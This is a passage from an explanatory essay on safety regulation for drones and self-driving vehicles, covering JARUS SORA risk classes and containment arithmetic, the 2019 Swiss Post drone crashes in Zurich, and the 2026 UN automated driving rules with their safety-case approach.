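The two results determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL, from I to VI. JARUS gives this as a table, in which the SAIL is either the final ground class minus one or the minimum for the air class (I for *a*, II for *b*, IV for *c* and VI for *d*), whichever is higher. The survey flight, with ground class 4 and air class *b*, gets SAIL III.

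The SAIL sets how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, on matters such as maintenance, crew training, the radio link, human error and bad weather. One objective requires the operator to define the environmental conditions for safe flight in measurable terms, much like an ODD. At SAIL I, the operator is exempt from demonstrating nine of the 17 to the regulator. At SAIL VI, all 17 require high "robustness", which combines how much a measure reduces risk with how good the evidence for it is. At the lowest grade of evidence, the operator only declares that the measure works. At the middle grade, it supplies test or operating data, and at the highest, a competent third party verifies the claim. Overall robustness is the lower of the two grades, so an excellent parachute supported only by a declaration has low robustness.

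### The arithmetic behind the classes

A simple model explains most of the ground risk table. Let *A* be the crash area, and assume that everyone inside it dies and nobody outside it does. This is close to the definition in draft guidelines from EASA (2023), where the "critical area" is the ground on which a falling drone would be expected to kill a person standing there. If *D* is the population density, a crash kills *A* × *D* people on average. To stay within one death per million hours, the crash rate may be at most

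λ = 10⁻⁶ / (*A* × *D*) per hour.

A crash area of 100 m² is 0.0001 km². At a population density of 500 people per km², it contains 0.05 people on average, so the operator can have at most 2 crashes in 100,000 hours. Over a town ten times as dense, the limit is a tenth of that.

SORA's classes give similar figures. Transpordiamet's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a paper in the Estonian transport administration's document register, assumes that an operation loses control at a rate of 10 to the power of minus the SAIL per hour, so a SAIL II operation loses control less than once in 100 hours. The next table compares the model with an 8-metre drone that uses no mitigations and flies where the air risk doesn't raise the SAIL.

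| People per km² | Deaths per crash (100 m²) | Crashes allowed per 100,000 hours | SAIL for an 8 m drone | Losses of control at that SAIL, per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 20 | IV | 10 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 2 | V | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | VI | 0.1 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 0.02 | outside SORA | – |

The last column is always half the third, so the 8-metre column corresponds to a crash area of 200 m². By the same calculation, the other columns correspond to 2, 20, 2,000 and 20,000 m². The official model is more elaborate, but EU Drone Port's *How to mitigate ground risk* lists nominal crash areas that grow similarly, by a factor of 10 to 17 at each step.

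Under SORA, analysts start from the people at risk and calculate how rarely the operator may lose control, whereas for a car's exposure rating they estimate how often a dangerous situation will arise.

### Containment and the people next door

So far the assessment covers only people under the planned flight and its buffer. A drone that flies away can reach other people, and the containment requirement is meant to prevent this. A common way to meet it is a flight termination system, which stops the motors when the drone reaches the boundary. Like the backup controllers on aircraft, this system doesn't depend on identifying what went wrong.

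JARUS defines loss of control by its outcome too. The operation has lost control when no contingency procedure can handle the situation, or when its outcome "highly relies on providence". A dead motor, a failed satellite receiver and a fault nobody thought of all count alike. Transpordiamet describes what has to happen for a drone to fly away: the operator loses control, the drone doesn't crash inside the volume or buffer, and the containment fails. If *c* is the share of losses of control that end in the adjacent area, the expected deaths there are λ × *c* × *A* × *D* per hour, where *D* is now the density of the adjacent area. The target is met when

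*c* ≤ 10⁻⁶ / (λ × *A* × *D*).

The adjacent area extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, but at least 5 and at most 35 kilometres. For the survey drone that is 5.4 kilometres. The operator calculates the average density there and checks for large outdoor crowds within 1 kilometre of the operational volume. These are the required grades of containment for a drone of up to 3 metres, without credit for roofs and with no crowd above 40,000 people in the first two density columns:

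| SAIL | Under 500 per km² | Under 5,000 | Under 50,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Low | Medium | High | Not allowed |
| III | Low | Low | Medium | Not allowed |
| IV | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| V and VI | Low | Low | Low | Low |

With the 20 m² crash area implied for this size of drone, at most one loss of control in 100 may end in the adjacent area if the operation is SAIL II and that area has 500 people per km². The limit is one in 1,000 at 5,000 people per km² and one in 10,000 at 50,000. Loss of control is ten times rarer at SAIL III, so containment can be ten times less reliable, and the grades in the table shift by one column. These values are inferences, because JARUS gives grades instead of probabilities. One weakness of the model is that SAIL I and II share a row, although by Transpordiamet's formula a SAIL I operation may lose control ten times as often.

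Air traffic affects containment requirements much less than people on the ground do. JARUS generally considers low containment sufficient next to any airspace, provided that the flight ends immediately if the drone leaves its volume. *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models* (del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov, 2025) shows through worked examples that busy neighbouring airspace could require the stricter of two containment grades under version 2.0.

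The older rule, quoted in Drones-VIP's *SORA Risk Assessment Process Part 2* (2024), required that "no probable failure" of the drone or a supporting system take the drone outside its volume, so engineers had to decide which failures were probable. A limit on *c* avoids that decision, but proving that a system meets the limit still takes some knowledge of what causes failures. If the same battery powers the flight computer and the termination system, a battery fault can disable both, and *c* for that fault is close to 1 however well the termination system performs in tests.

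The average density can also understate the risk when people live close to the flight area. JARUS uses the average because it assumes that a drone flies away in a random direction for a random time, but such a drone is more likely to crash in any given square kilometre near the start than in one far away. Suppose a town with 5,000 people per km² fills the first kilometre around a small flight area, and the next four kilometres are empty. The town covers 1/25 of the area, so the average is 200 people per km² and a SAIL II drone needs only low containment. But if the drone is equally likely to come down at any distance up to 5 kilometres, it has a one in five chance of coming down in the town. The effective density is then 1,000 people per km², which would call for medium containment. The separate check for crowds near the flight area doesn't correct this, because it covers only very large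 gatherings.

### The drone that fell in a Zurich wood

In 2019, Swiss Post was transporting laboratory samples with drones that the American company Matternet built and operated. On 25 January, a short circuit probably cut power to one drone's satellite navigation over Lake Zurich. According to IPC's *Swiss Post to resume drone flights for medical services* (2019), the drone stopped its rotors and opened its parachute, as designed, and came down on the lake. IEEE Spectrum's *Swiss Post suspends drone delivery service after second crash* reports that Matternet then installed fully redundant navigation and power systems.

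On 9 May, a second drone crashed in a wood in Zurich, about 50 metres from two kindergarten teachers and a group of children. It was flying back empty to the University Hospital. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2390*, published in 2023, reconstructs the flight from the drone's memory card.

The drone carried three inertial units, but its software could compare the results from only two. Matternet had selected units 1 and 3, which had agreed well in earlier test flights. About 50 seconds after take-off, strong vibrations began and unit 3 started to diverge from the other two. The cause of the vibrations remains unknown, though the investigators suspect something like a bird strike or a damaged propeller. Units 1 and 2 still agreed, but the software wasn't using unit 2, so it could not determine which of its two sources was wrong. Twenty-two seconds later,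 the disagreement passed a limit and the software ended the flight, about 100 metres above the ground.

The drone's motors stopped and the parachute came out, but its single rope ran over a sharp edge where it was attached to the drone. When the opening parachute pulled the rope tight, the edge cut it, and the drone fell without slowing down. Nobody was hurt, although people nearby had not heard the warning signal.

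Under SORA, both flights count as losses of control, because an unplanned termination counts even when the drone comes down inside its volume. Ending the flights kept both drones from flying away, which is what containment is meant to prevent. But in May, the measure meant to protect the people directly below failed.

The board also questioned whether the flights had to end so abruptly. In January the drone was still stable, so a landing under power might have been possible. In neither case could the supervisor on the ground do anything before the motors stopped. The board recommended that the drone first attempt a controlled end to the flight. In SORA's terms, Matternet's drones went straight to an emergency procedure without trying a contingency procedure. But a drone with faulty navigation could leave its volume during the attempt, so the attempt needs a time limit or a boundary that still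 triggers the parachute.

### What a parachute is worth

The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA) says that SORA was already the basis of its approval in 2019. The investigators' report doesn't state how much credit the parachute had received before the crash. When operations resumed, FOCA accepted the parachute at high robustness, which lowers the ground risk class by two in SORA version 2.5.

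Lowering the ground class by two lets the operator lose control far more often. Suppose the drone belongs in the 3-metre column (its never-exceed speed was 30 metres per second) and flies over a district with up to 5,000 people per km². Its ground class is 6, which puts it at SAIL V and allows one loss of control in 100,000 hours. With the parachute, the class falls to 4 and the level to SAIL III, which allows one in 1,000 hours. The parachute has to prevent 99% of the deaths to offset this hundredfold increase.

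Let *f* be the chance that the parachute fails and *k* the chance that a drone descending under a working parachute kills someone it would otherwise have killed. The share of deaths that remains is

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *k*,

and it must be no more than 0.01. Even if a drone under a parachute never killed anyone, the parachute could fail at most once in 100 deployments. In the two emergencies of 2019 it failed once. If the true failure rate had been 1%, the chance of at least one failure in two deployments would have been only 2%. That is a small sample, and people would have paid less attention to a second success, but it hardly supports the credit. By the rule of three, a manufacturer needs about 300 successful deployments in realistic conditions to show a failure rate below 1%.

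The other term, *k*, is just as uncertain. The investigators calculated that the drone would land under its parachute with 118 joules of energy when empty and 165 when fully loaded. A fall from 100 metres gives the empty drone up to 11,000 joules, so a working parachute removes about 99% of the energy. It may not prevent 99% of the deaths, because both landing energies exceed 80 joules, the threshold authorities have long used for fatal injuries, which comes from military research from around the First World War. To protect against injury, newer US rules for flights over people set limits of about 15 and 34 joules, depending on the type of operation.

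A parachute also spreads the risk over a larger area. From 100 metres, the empty drone would take about 22 seconds to come down under its parachute, and in the strongest steady wind allowed at the time, 8 metres per second, it would drift about 170 metres. That is well beyond a 100-metre buffer, so JARUS requires operators to check the buffer again whenever they count a parachute as reducing the risk.

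An industry standard for drone parachutes, ASTM F3322, had existed since September 2018. It already required that sharp edges not cut the ropes, so it would have helped with *f*, but FOCA made compliance a condition only after the crash. The standard does little for *k*, because it leaves limits on landing energy to the authorities, most of which had none when it appeared.

Matternet removed the sharp edges, sheathed the area in steel, added a second rope and fitted a louder siren. It also cut the maximum speed from 20 to 16 metres per second and switched the software to units 1 and 2, whose mountings damp vibrations, keeping unit 3 as a backup. These changes address the way the parachute failed and make a similar false alarm less likely. The published list, which Matternet calls incomplete, doesn't include a slower descent. The board recommended making the landing energy safe for people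 on the ground, and FOCA lists that recommendation as implemented.

### Maps that miss the people

The calculation requires an estimate of how many people are on the ground, and the Zurich crash shows how hard that can be to get right. For operators without a suitable map, JARUS offers verbal descriptions of population density, which list forests, where nobody lives, as an example of land with fewer than five people per km². But if the kindergarten group had 12 people (an assumed number), the density in the surrounding square of 200 by 200 metres was 300 per km² that morning.

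The smallest squares that JARUS suggests for population maps are about that size, and it recommends larger ones for higher flights. Del Estal Herrero and colleagues, who work or worked for drone companies, think the squares are a poor fit for very low flights. A drone that inspects a pylon at 20 metres endangers only a small patch of ground, but its ground class depends on everyone in the square. The squares can also understate the risk, such as when a crowded street market shares a square with an empty park.

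There is also a dispute over how to measure population density on routes that cross both town and country. Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* reports that operators used to average the density along the route. Suppose a drone flies 9 kilometres over fields with 5 people per km² and 1 kilometre over a town with 5,000. The average is about 500 per km², which gives the right number of expected deaths per flight hour, the measure used in the target. But averaging lets the operator offset the danger to the town with time spent over fields, which doesn't make the people in the town any safer. Version 2.5 requires operators to use the highest density on the route, which raises the class by one in this example. This is stricter than needed to meet the target, but fairer to the people who bear most of the risk.

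Version 2.5 deals with some of these problems. It replaces loose terms such as "populated" with numbers, and applicants may correct a map using satellite images, inspections or local knowledge. But someone still has to know about the playgroup, because a map of where people live won't show it.

### Levels that look like measurements

JARUS describes the SAIL in two ways that are hard to reconcile. The summary says each level corresponds to a maximum rate of losing control, while the guidance on the same step says the SAIL "is not quantitative" and stands for a set of objectives, activities and evidence. An operator that meets the objectives for SAIL III has followed good practice for that level, but nobody has measured whether it loses control less than once in 1,000 hours.

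The investigators take 1,600 hours as a typical time between failures for one motor unit. By that figure, a drone with four motors, which can't stay up on three, would crash about once in 400 hours from motor failure alone. That rate is acceptable for SAIL II but is 2.5 times the limit for SAIL III. A drone with six motors can usually land after losing one, and the investigators roughly estimate that it would lose two once in 85,000 hours. At SAIL III, the objective for system reliability requires only low robustness, for which a declaration from the applicant is normally enough.

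Test flights could show whether a drone loses control rarely enough for the lower levels. The rule of three requires 3,000 flight hours without a loss of control for SAIL III, which a small fleet can fly in a few months, and 300,000 hours for SAIL V. EASA (2023) slides on the draft of version 2.5 list functional tests among the changes to the annex on safety objectives, so the new version gives flight evidence a clearer role.

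The steps between classes are also coarse. Over a city with up to 50,000 people per km², a small drone weighing 251 grams is in class 6, while one weighing 250 grams is in class 1 if it flies no faster than 25 metres per second. Very light drones are much less dangerous, but one gram doesn't reduce the risk by a factor of 100,000. Applicants who think a column misrepresents their drone may use the underlying formula instead.

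The air risk is still a matter of judgement. According to EASA's slides, the air risk annexes stayed the same "due to lack of time", and JARUS lists the theory behind the air risk model as still in preparation. The SAIL therefore combines a calculated ground risk class with an air risk class taken from a decision tree.

Version 2.5 is stricter for many operators. Del Estal Herrero and colleagues found that it tends to raise the ground class before mitigation, by as much as three. They want regulators to accept partial credit for softer impacts more readily and to allow version 2.0 for a few more years. Their case is reasonable for a drone that inspects crops a few metres above an empty field. For flights over a city, the Zurich crash is a reason to ask for more evidence before giving such credit.

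### Many flights over the same town

The target is a rate per flight hour, so it doesn't limit the total number of deaths. If 100 delivery drones each fly over a town for ten hours a day and exactly meet the target, together they fly 365,000 hours a year and kill about one person every three years. With 1,000 drones, the town can expect three or four deaths a year, even though each flight is as safe as before. Waymo's dark-signal rule had a similar weakness, since it worked for each car but not for the whole fleet.

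Defenders of the target can argue that a thousand drones replace many van journeys, which also kill people. That may well be true, but SORA has no step for checking it. JARUS tells operators who fly several drones together, as in light shows, to look for faults that could affect them all at once. A delivery company's drones also share software and parts, and every Matternet drone with the same sharp edge could have cut its own rope. SORA lets regulators add their own requirements, so a town's regulator could set a yearly limit on expected deaths and divide it among the operators.

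## The United Nations rules on automated driving of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in which governments agree on common vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for self-driving road vehicles. These rules rely much less on numbers than the JARUS tables for drone operators, which turn population density into a required level of safety. A manufacturer has to argue that its system is safe, support the argument with evidence and keep checking the system's safety once the vehicles are on the road.

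UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main duties. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, proof that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and continuous monitoring after the vehicles enter service. Each vehicle must also record safety-relevant data.

### Two texts under two treaties

The forum put these duties into two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, because its members belong to two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a public authority examines a vehicle type before it goes on sale, and the other member countries recognise the approval. The 1998 treaty also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

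| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Effect | Binds the member countries that apply it | None until a country writes it into its own law |
| Start | About 30 January 2027, unless too many members object | Whenever each country chooses |
| Way out | Object, or give notice of not applying it | Explain in writing why the country can't adopt it |

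UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but that was too early for No. 185, which was still a draft in the treaty notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). If no more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, the draft will then count as adopted and take effect immediately. The GTR entry in the last row of the table is based on the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the American regulator NHTSA, which also explains that a country may choose to incorporate only parts of the GTR.

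China has moved fastest. Its delegate told the forum's working party in January that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), part of a website that summarises the forum's documents. China published its mandatory standard on 30 July, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

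The United States has started with voluntary guidance. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027, and the guidance may include chapters on remote assistance, work zones, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). These topics cover most of what went wrong for Cruise and Waymo, but neither company would have to follow the guidance.

### What a vehicle must do outside its ODD

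The rules cover normal driving, critical situations and failures. In its comments on the draft, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) explains that in each of these the manufacturer has to show that the vehicle manages the limits of its ODD safely and moves to a minimal risk condition when necessary. A manufacturer that declares that its car won't drive in floods therefore still has to show that the car responds safely if it encounters one.

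A British paper from September, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lists the events that can lead to a fallback: a collision, a fault, a remote command to shut down, an exit from the ODD, and a person's failure to take over when asked. The last applies to systems that require a "fallback user", somebody in the vehicle who must be ready to drive. A robotaxi with only passengers on board has to complete the fallback without a fallback user.

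The draft of January 2026 contained a rule for collisions, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) quotes as "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". The Alliance represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States. Under this rule, Cruise's robotaxi would have waited for the police or another official instead of driving off with a woman underneath.

The Alliance objects that help may be far away in much of the country. This is a fair point about fast rural roads, where a car that waits an hour for an officer may well be hit from behind. But a car that moves because nobody has come is relying on its own sensors to detect what is under it, which is how Cruise's car failed. A British proposal for the accompanying guidance is a partial answer. It would let manufacturers use remote staff to help follow an official's instructions, or let the official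 drive the vehicle (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). Remote staff could shorten the wait if they had a clear view of the whole underside.

No manufacturer can list every situation, so some requirements specify outcomes instead. One requirement in the January draft for automated driving systems (ADS) is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". Like the ground-clearance rule in Auto GCAS, this applies however the danger arises, but a vehicle can obey it only if it recognises what is in front of it.

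Assessors can look for such gaps themselves. According to a European Commission proposal for the guidance, they may run confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, on a track or in simulation. For example, an assessor could test how a car responds to a flooded road when its ODD excludes floods. Another Commission proposal suggests judging the coverage of the manufacturer's own tests by considering the operating environment, the driving skills required, the types of scenario and the rules of the road together. None of these is enough alone. For instance, a manufacturer could test every type of scenario in sunshine and still know little about how the car performs in rain.

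A rule that specifies outcomes still depends on how its terms are defined. The animal-welfare group Sentient Futures asked the working party to count animals as road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments* (2026), some experts asked in response whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and the experts postponed the question of definition until after the vote.

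A larger omission is remote assistance, which the working group itself lists as missing from the first version, along with connectivity and a standard vocabulary for describing ODDs. During the power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars waited for answers that came too late. The first version has no specific requirement for that case, and a British paper from October suggests adding one on how a vehicle should perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

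### From "minimal" to "mitigated" risk

In May, the drafters proposed replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table in each text. The working party amended the fallback requirements again before the vote, and its members have used the term "mitigated risk condition" since.

The new term, "mitigated", is weaker than "minimal" but more accurate. "Minimal" implies that no other available state would be safer, which a car can hardly determine. A robotaxi that stops on streetcar tracks, for example, has probably lowered some risks and raised others. "Mitigated" requires only that the risk go down, without specifying how far or for whom. A manufacturer could still use the term for a stop that halves the passengers' risk and doubles that of the drivers behind. The safety case therefore has to compare the alternatives, because the term no longer implies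 that someone has done so.

Three months after the vote, Britain still listed as open questions how to define an exit from the operational design domain (ODD), how to assess its risks, and what the vehicle should do afterwards. These questions included whether a system should switch itself off after leaving its ODD and, if so, what it should keep recording. The minutes after an exit may be the most useful part of the record for an investigator.

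The International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships has a similar structure. It requires an "operational envelope" (the conditions in which the ship can operate safely) and a fallback state for when the ship can't stay within it. Stopping is a weaker fallback at sea than on the road, because a ship needs a long distance to stop and then drifts with the wind and current. A ship may have to anchor near a coast but hold its heading in a storm, so it needs several fallback states. The organisation's 2025 timetable planned for a voluntary code to be adopted in May 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect in January 2032.

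### The competent and careful driver

The general safety requirement is that the system must be free of unreasonable risk and must drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The second part is stricter than a comparison with the average driver. Waymo's cars may well have fewer serious crashes than people do, but a competent and careful driver does not steer between traffic cones towards road workers. Such a driver also does not pass a loading school bus, although many real drivers do.

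A report by the Scottish Law Commission discusses this standard alongside two others: as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Some of the people consulted thought all three were too low. The standards differ most in rare conditions. A fleet with a good record on ordinary roads can meet the average-driver standard even if it has no plan for smoke or floods. Being as safe as a driver who causes no accident is more demanding, but a car could achieve this by stopping where it blocks other traffic.

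GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the standard as a general concept and leaves manufacturers free to decide how to apply it. Manufacturers explain their own method, take national differences into account and may combine several approaches. The guidance does not presume that any approach is better than the others. If one company built a mathematical model of a driver and another asked a panel of driving examiners to judge recordings, they could reach opposite verdicts on the same manoeuvre.

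"Unreasonable risk" also needs interpretation. SAE proposed guidance under which a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one "within the declared ODD". A narrow reading would exempt the San Antonio car's failure once Waymo had excluded flooded roads from its ODD. That would defeat the requirement to manage the ODD's boundary. A manufacturer should therefore treat failing to recognise that the car is leaving its ODD as a fault inside the ODD, because the car is still inside when the system should detect the exit.

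### A careful driver in numbers

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping, at first only up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Guidance attached to it defines how a careful driver responds when another car starts to cut in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger, counted from the moment the other car has moved 0.375 metres off its line, and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The deceleration then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 *g*, or 7.6 metres per second squared.

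If this driver would have avoided the collision, it counts as preventable, and the system has to avoid it too. To see where the line falls, let *u* be the speed at which the two cars approach each other, and suppose that the car cutting in keeps its speed. The gap shrinks at the full rate for 1.15 seconds. While the braking builds up, *u* falls by about 2.3 m/s, and full braking removes the rest. The smallest gap from which the model driver escapes is then

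gap = 1.75*u* − 0.46 + (*u* − 2.28)² / (2 × 7.6).

| Closing speed | Smallest preventable gap |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 9 m |
| 10 m/s | 21 m |
| 15 m/s | 36 m |

If a car cuts in 25 metres ahead at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the system has to avoid a collision. If the gap is 15 metres, the collision counts as unpreventable and the system only has to reduce the harm. Two engineers with the same recording will reach the same verdict, which the phrase "competent and careful" can't ensure on its own. The IEEE 2846 standard, by comparison, names the quantities but doesn't set their values.

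The model driver reacts faster than the typical drivers in Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash, but a machine may react faster than both. At 10 m/s, a machine that starts braking after 0.3 seconds instead of 1.15 can avoid a collision if the gap is about 12 metres. Between 12 and 21 metres, a collision would be excusable under the model even though the machine could have prevented it, so the model's figures are better used as a minimum standard than as a target.

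They also apply only to the manoeuvres they were worked out for. A reaction delay and a braking strength don't determine whether a vehicle should enter smoke, or how long it should wait beside a school bus. No. 185 covers far more situations than No. 157 but gives up most of that precision. No. 157 is moving towards No. 185, since the working party adopted amendments to No. 157's provisions on safety management in September 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

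### How risk assessment stays connected to the specification

The new rules use risk assessment in three places. The safety management system is the company's procedure for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and controlling changes. The safety case contains the resulting claims about a particular system and the evidence for each. In-service monitoring then tests those claims against what the vehicles encounter on the road.

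A flooded road shows how the three fit together. Engineers identify the hazard, require the car to stop before water it might not be able to cross, and support that requirement with tests. If a car later drives into water, the manufacturer has to find out whether the requirement was wrong, the tests were too easy or the car failed to detect the water. It then changes the specification and the safety case together. Waymo did much of this after San Antonio, but under its own company procedure. The UN rules would let an authority audit such a procedure before an incident.

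The link depends on the quality of the reports. The draft requires prompt notification of critical occurrences, early reports on both critical and less serious "significant" occurrences, and periodic reports on trends. The Alliance wants narrower thresholds, because "medical attention" could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and a car may need a tow truck after minor damage to a sensor. Consumer Reports wants the reports to state whether the vehicle had left its ODD, whether it began a fallback, whether remote staff were involved and how many miles the fleet had driven.

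Both have a point, but the second matters more for unexpected conditions. Waymo's 11 closed-lane events in the autumn of 2026 involved no collision, so thresholds based on injury and towing would have missed them all. A count of unplanned ODD exits per million miles would directly test the manufacturer's assumptions. But it would miss every exit the car failed to notice, so somebody has to check samples of ordinary driving for those.

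The European Commission has studied warning signs that come before a crash. It used recordings from human drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the car in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A manufacturer can measure such indicators long before it has enough injury data, though following distance is of little use for assessing risks from floods or closed lanes.

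### An argument for wildfire smoke

The rules require a safety case but don't prescribe a method for building one. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) offers a method from the University of York. Its top-level claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. This is split into two claims, one for operation within the defined operating context and one for operation outside it. The second claim has its own stage in the method and its own evidence, and it covers both unplanned exits from the context and planned ones, such as a person taking over the controls.

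Heavy wildfire smoke is a good test because a robotaxi's makers would probably exclude it from the ODD, but the car could still encounter it. The left-hand column of the table below follows the stage's six activities. The rest of the table is a rough, invented example.

| SACE activity | Claim about smoke | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assess operation outside the context | At full speed, the car can't stop within the distance it sees | Stopping distances, fire records for its routes |
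| Recognise the boundary | The car detects visibility below 100 metres | Trials in artificial smoke, by day and night |
| Manage the transitions | It slows in time, and speeds up only after the air has stayed clear | Simulated smoke fronts of different depths |
| Define and validate a minimum risk strategy | Driving out slowly is usually safer than stopping in the lane | Comparison of risks, review by fire services |
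| Demonstrate the strategy | The car carries it out when sensors are impaired | Repeated staged runs |
| Assemble the argument | Together, these claims keep the risk acceptable | All of the above |

Suppose the car drives at 25 metres per second (56 mph), reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 75 metres to stop, so a boundary at 100 metres leaves a margin of 25 metres. If it keeps that speed when it can see only 40 metres, it hits a stationary vehicle at nearly 19 metres per second. To stop within 40 metres, it has to slow to about 17.7 metres per second.

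Slowing to that speed at a gentle 2 metres per second squared also takes about 91 metres, including the reaction distance. If visibility drops from 100 to 40 metres over a shorter distance, the car must either brake harder, which endangers anyone following, or have slowed before it reached the smoke. Warnings from the fire service could allow it to slow early enough. They would also help with recognition, the weakest claim in the table, because smoke can impair both the sensors and any monitor that relies on them.

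The better strategy depends on how long the air takes to clear or help takes to arrive. Suppose the risk of a serious collision is 1 in 10,000 for each minute that the car stands in the lane, and 1 in 5,000 for each minute that it creeps forward. If the car needs five minutes to drive out of the smoke, the risk is 0.1%, the same as for waiting ten minutes. Waiting is therefore safer only if the air clears or help arrives within ten minutes. Near the fire, waiting may be much worse, since the passengers would be breathing smoke in the path of the flames. A car with a side road nearby could turn off and avoid the choice.

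The staged runs for the demonstration would have to include darkness, ash on the sensors and abandoned cars in the road, which may all occur at once in a wildfire.

The SACE method takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, covers only work done before a system enters service, and applies to one system at a time. An evacuation with several hundred robotaxis on two roads out of a town would need a further argument about the fleet.

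### Arguments or pass marks

Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". Canada, China, the European Union, Britain, the United States and the manufacturers' international association, OICA, praised the result. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, also contrasts the safety case with a single performance threshold. In *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, Gardner (2026) says the approach's advantage is that it favours no particular technology and leaves room for innovation.

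The best reason for requiring companies to argue that their systems are safe is that fixed tests cover only conditions somebody has already thought of. No regulator would have written a test for the Cruise crash before it happened, but a duty to argue that pulling over is safe might have led the company to identify the hazard. Fixed tests also encourage companies to design for the test, and the tests become outdated as the technology changes.

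Consumer Reports and the Alliance both think the rules are too vague. Consumer Reports says that comparing the system with a human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance, which supported adopting the GTR, agrees and adds that nobody has defined how much validation is "sufficient". It also considers a flat ban on causing collisions unachievable, because objects can be hidden and vehicles can't stop instantly. SAE's proposed guidance would soften the ban in practice. If the system helped cause a collision during approval tests, the manufacturer would have to find the cause and show that it had corrected it.

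Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagree about the remedy. Consumer Reports wants independent review of each safety case, so that the case doesn't become an "unreviewed" statement by the company about itself. The Alliance defends self-certification, arguing that outside review doesn't remove the subjectivity and that outsiders may lack the technical capacity to judge such systems. Limited capacity is a real problem, and it may get worse. Japan has pointed out that errors are harder to reproduce or trace to a cause when one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. But the Alliance's objection about subjectivity applies equally to self-certification, because the company's own judgement is just as subjective and the company has an interest in the result.

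The vagueness has practical effects. A Commission proposal dropped the references to numbers of users and statistical methods from guidance on how fully to test the fallback response. If a manufacturer tests 30 people and all of them take over in time, the failure rate could still be as high as 10%. Britain has also found requirements in No. 185 with no matching assessments, and assessments with no matching requirements.

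Combining fixed tests with a safety case would answer most of these objections. Regulators could set tests for hazards that have already hurt or nearly hurt people, such as a person lying against the bumper, a loading school bus and a coned-off lane, and use the safety case to cover the rest. Passing the tests would be a minimum requirement, and regulators could add a test for each new kind of failure in service. Local authorities would still need the power to act before a test is added, as Consumer Reports argues and as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.
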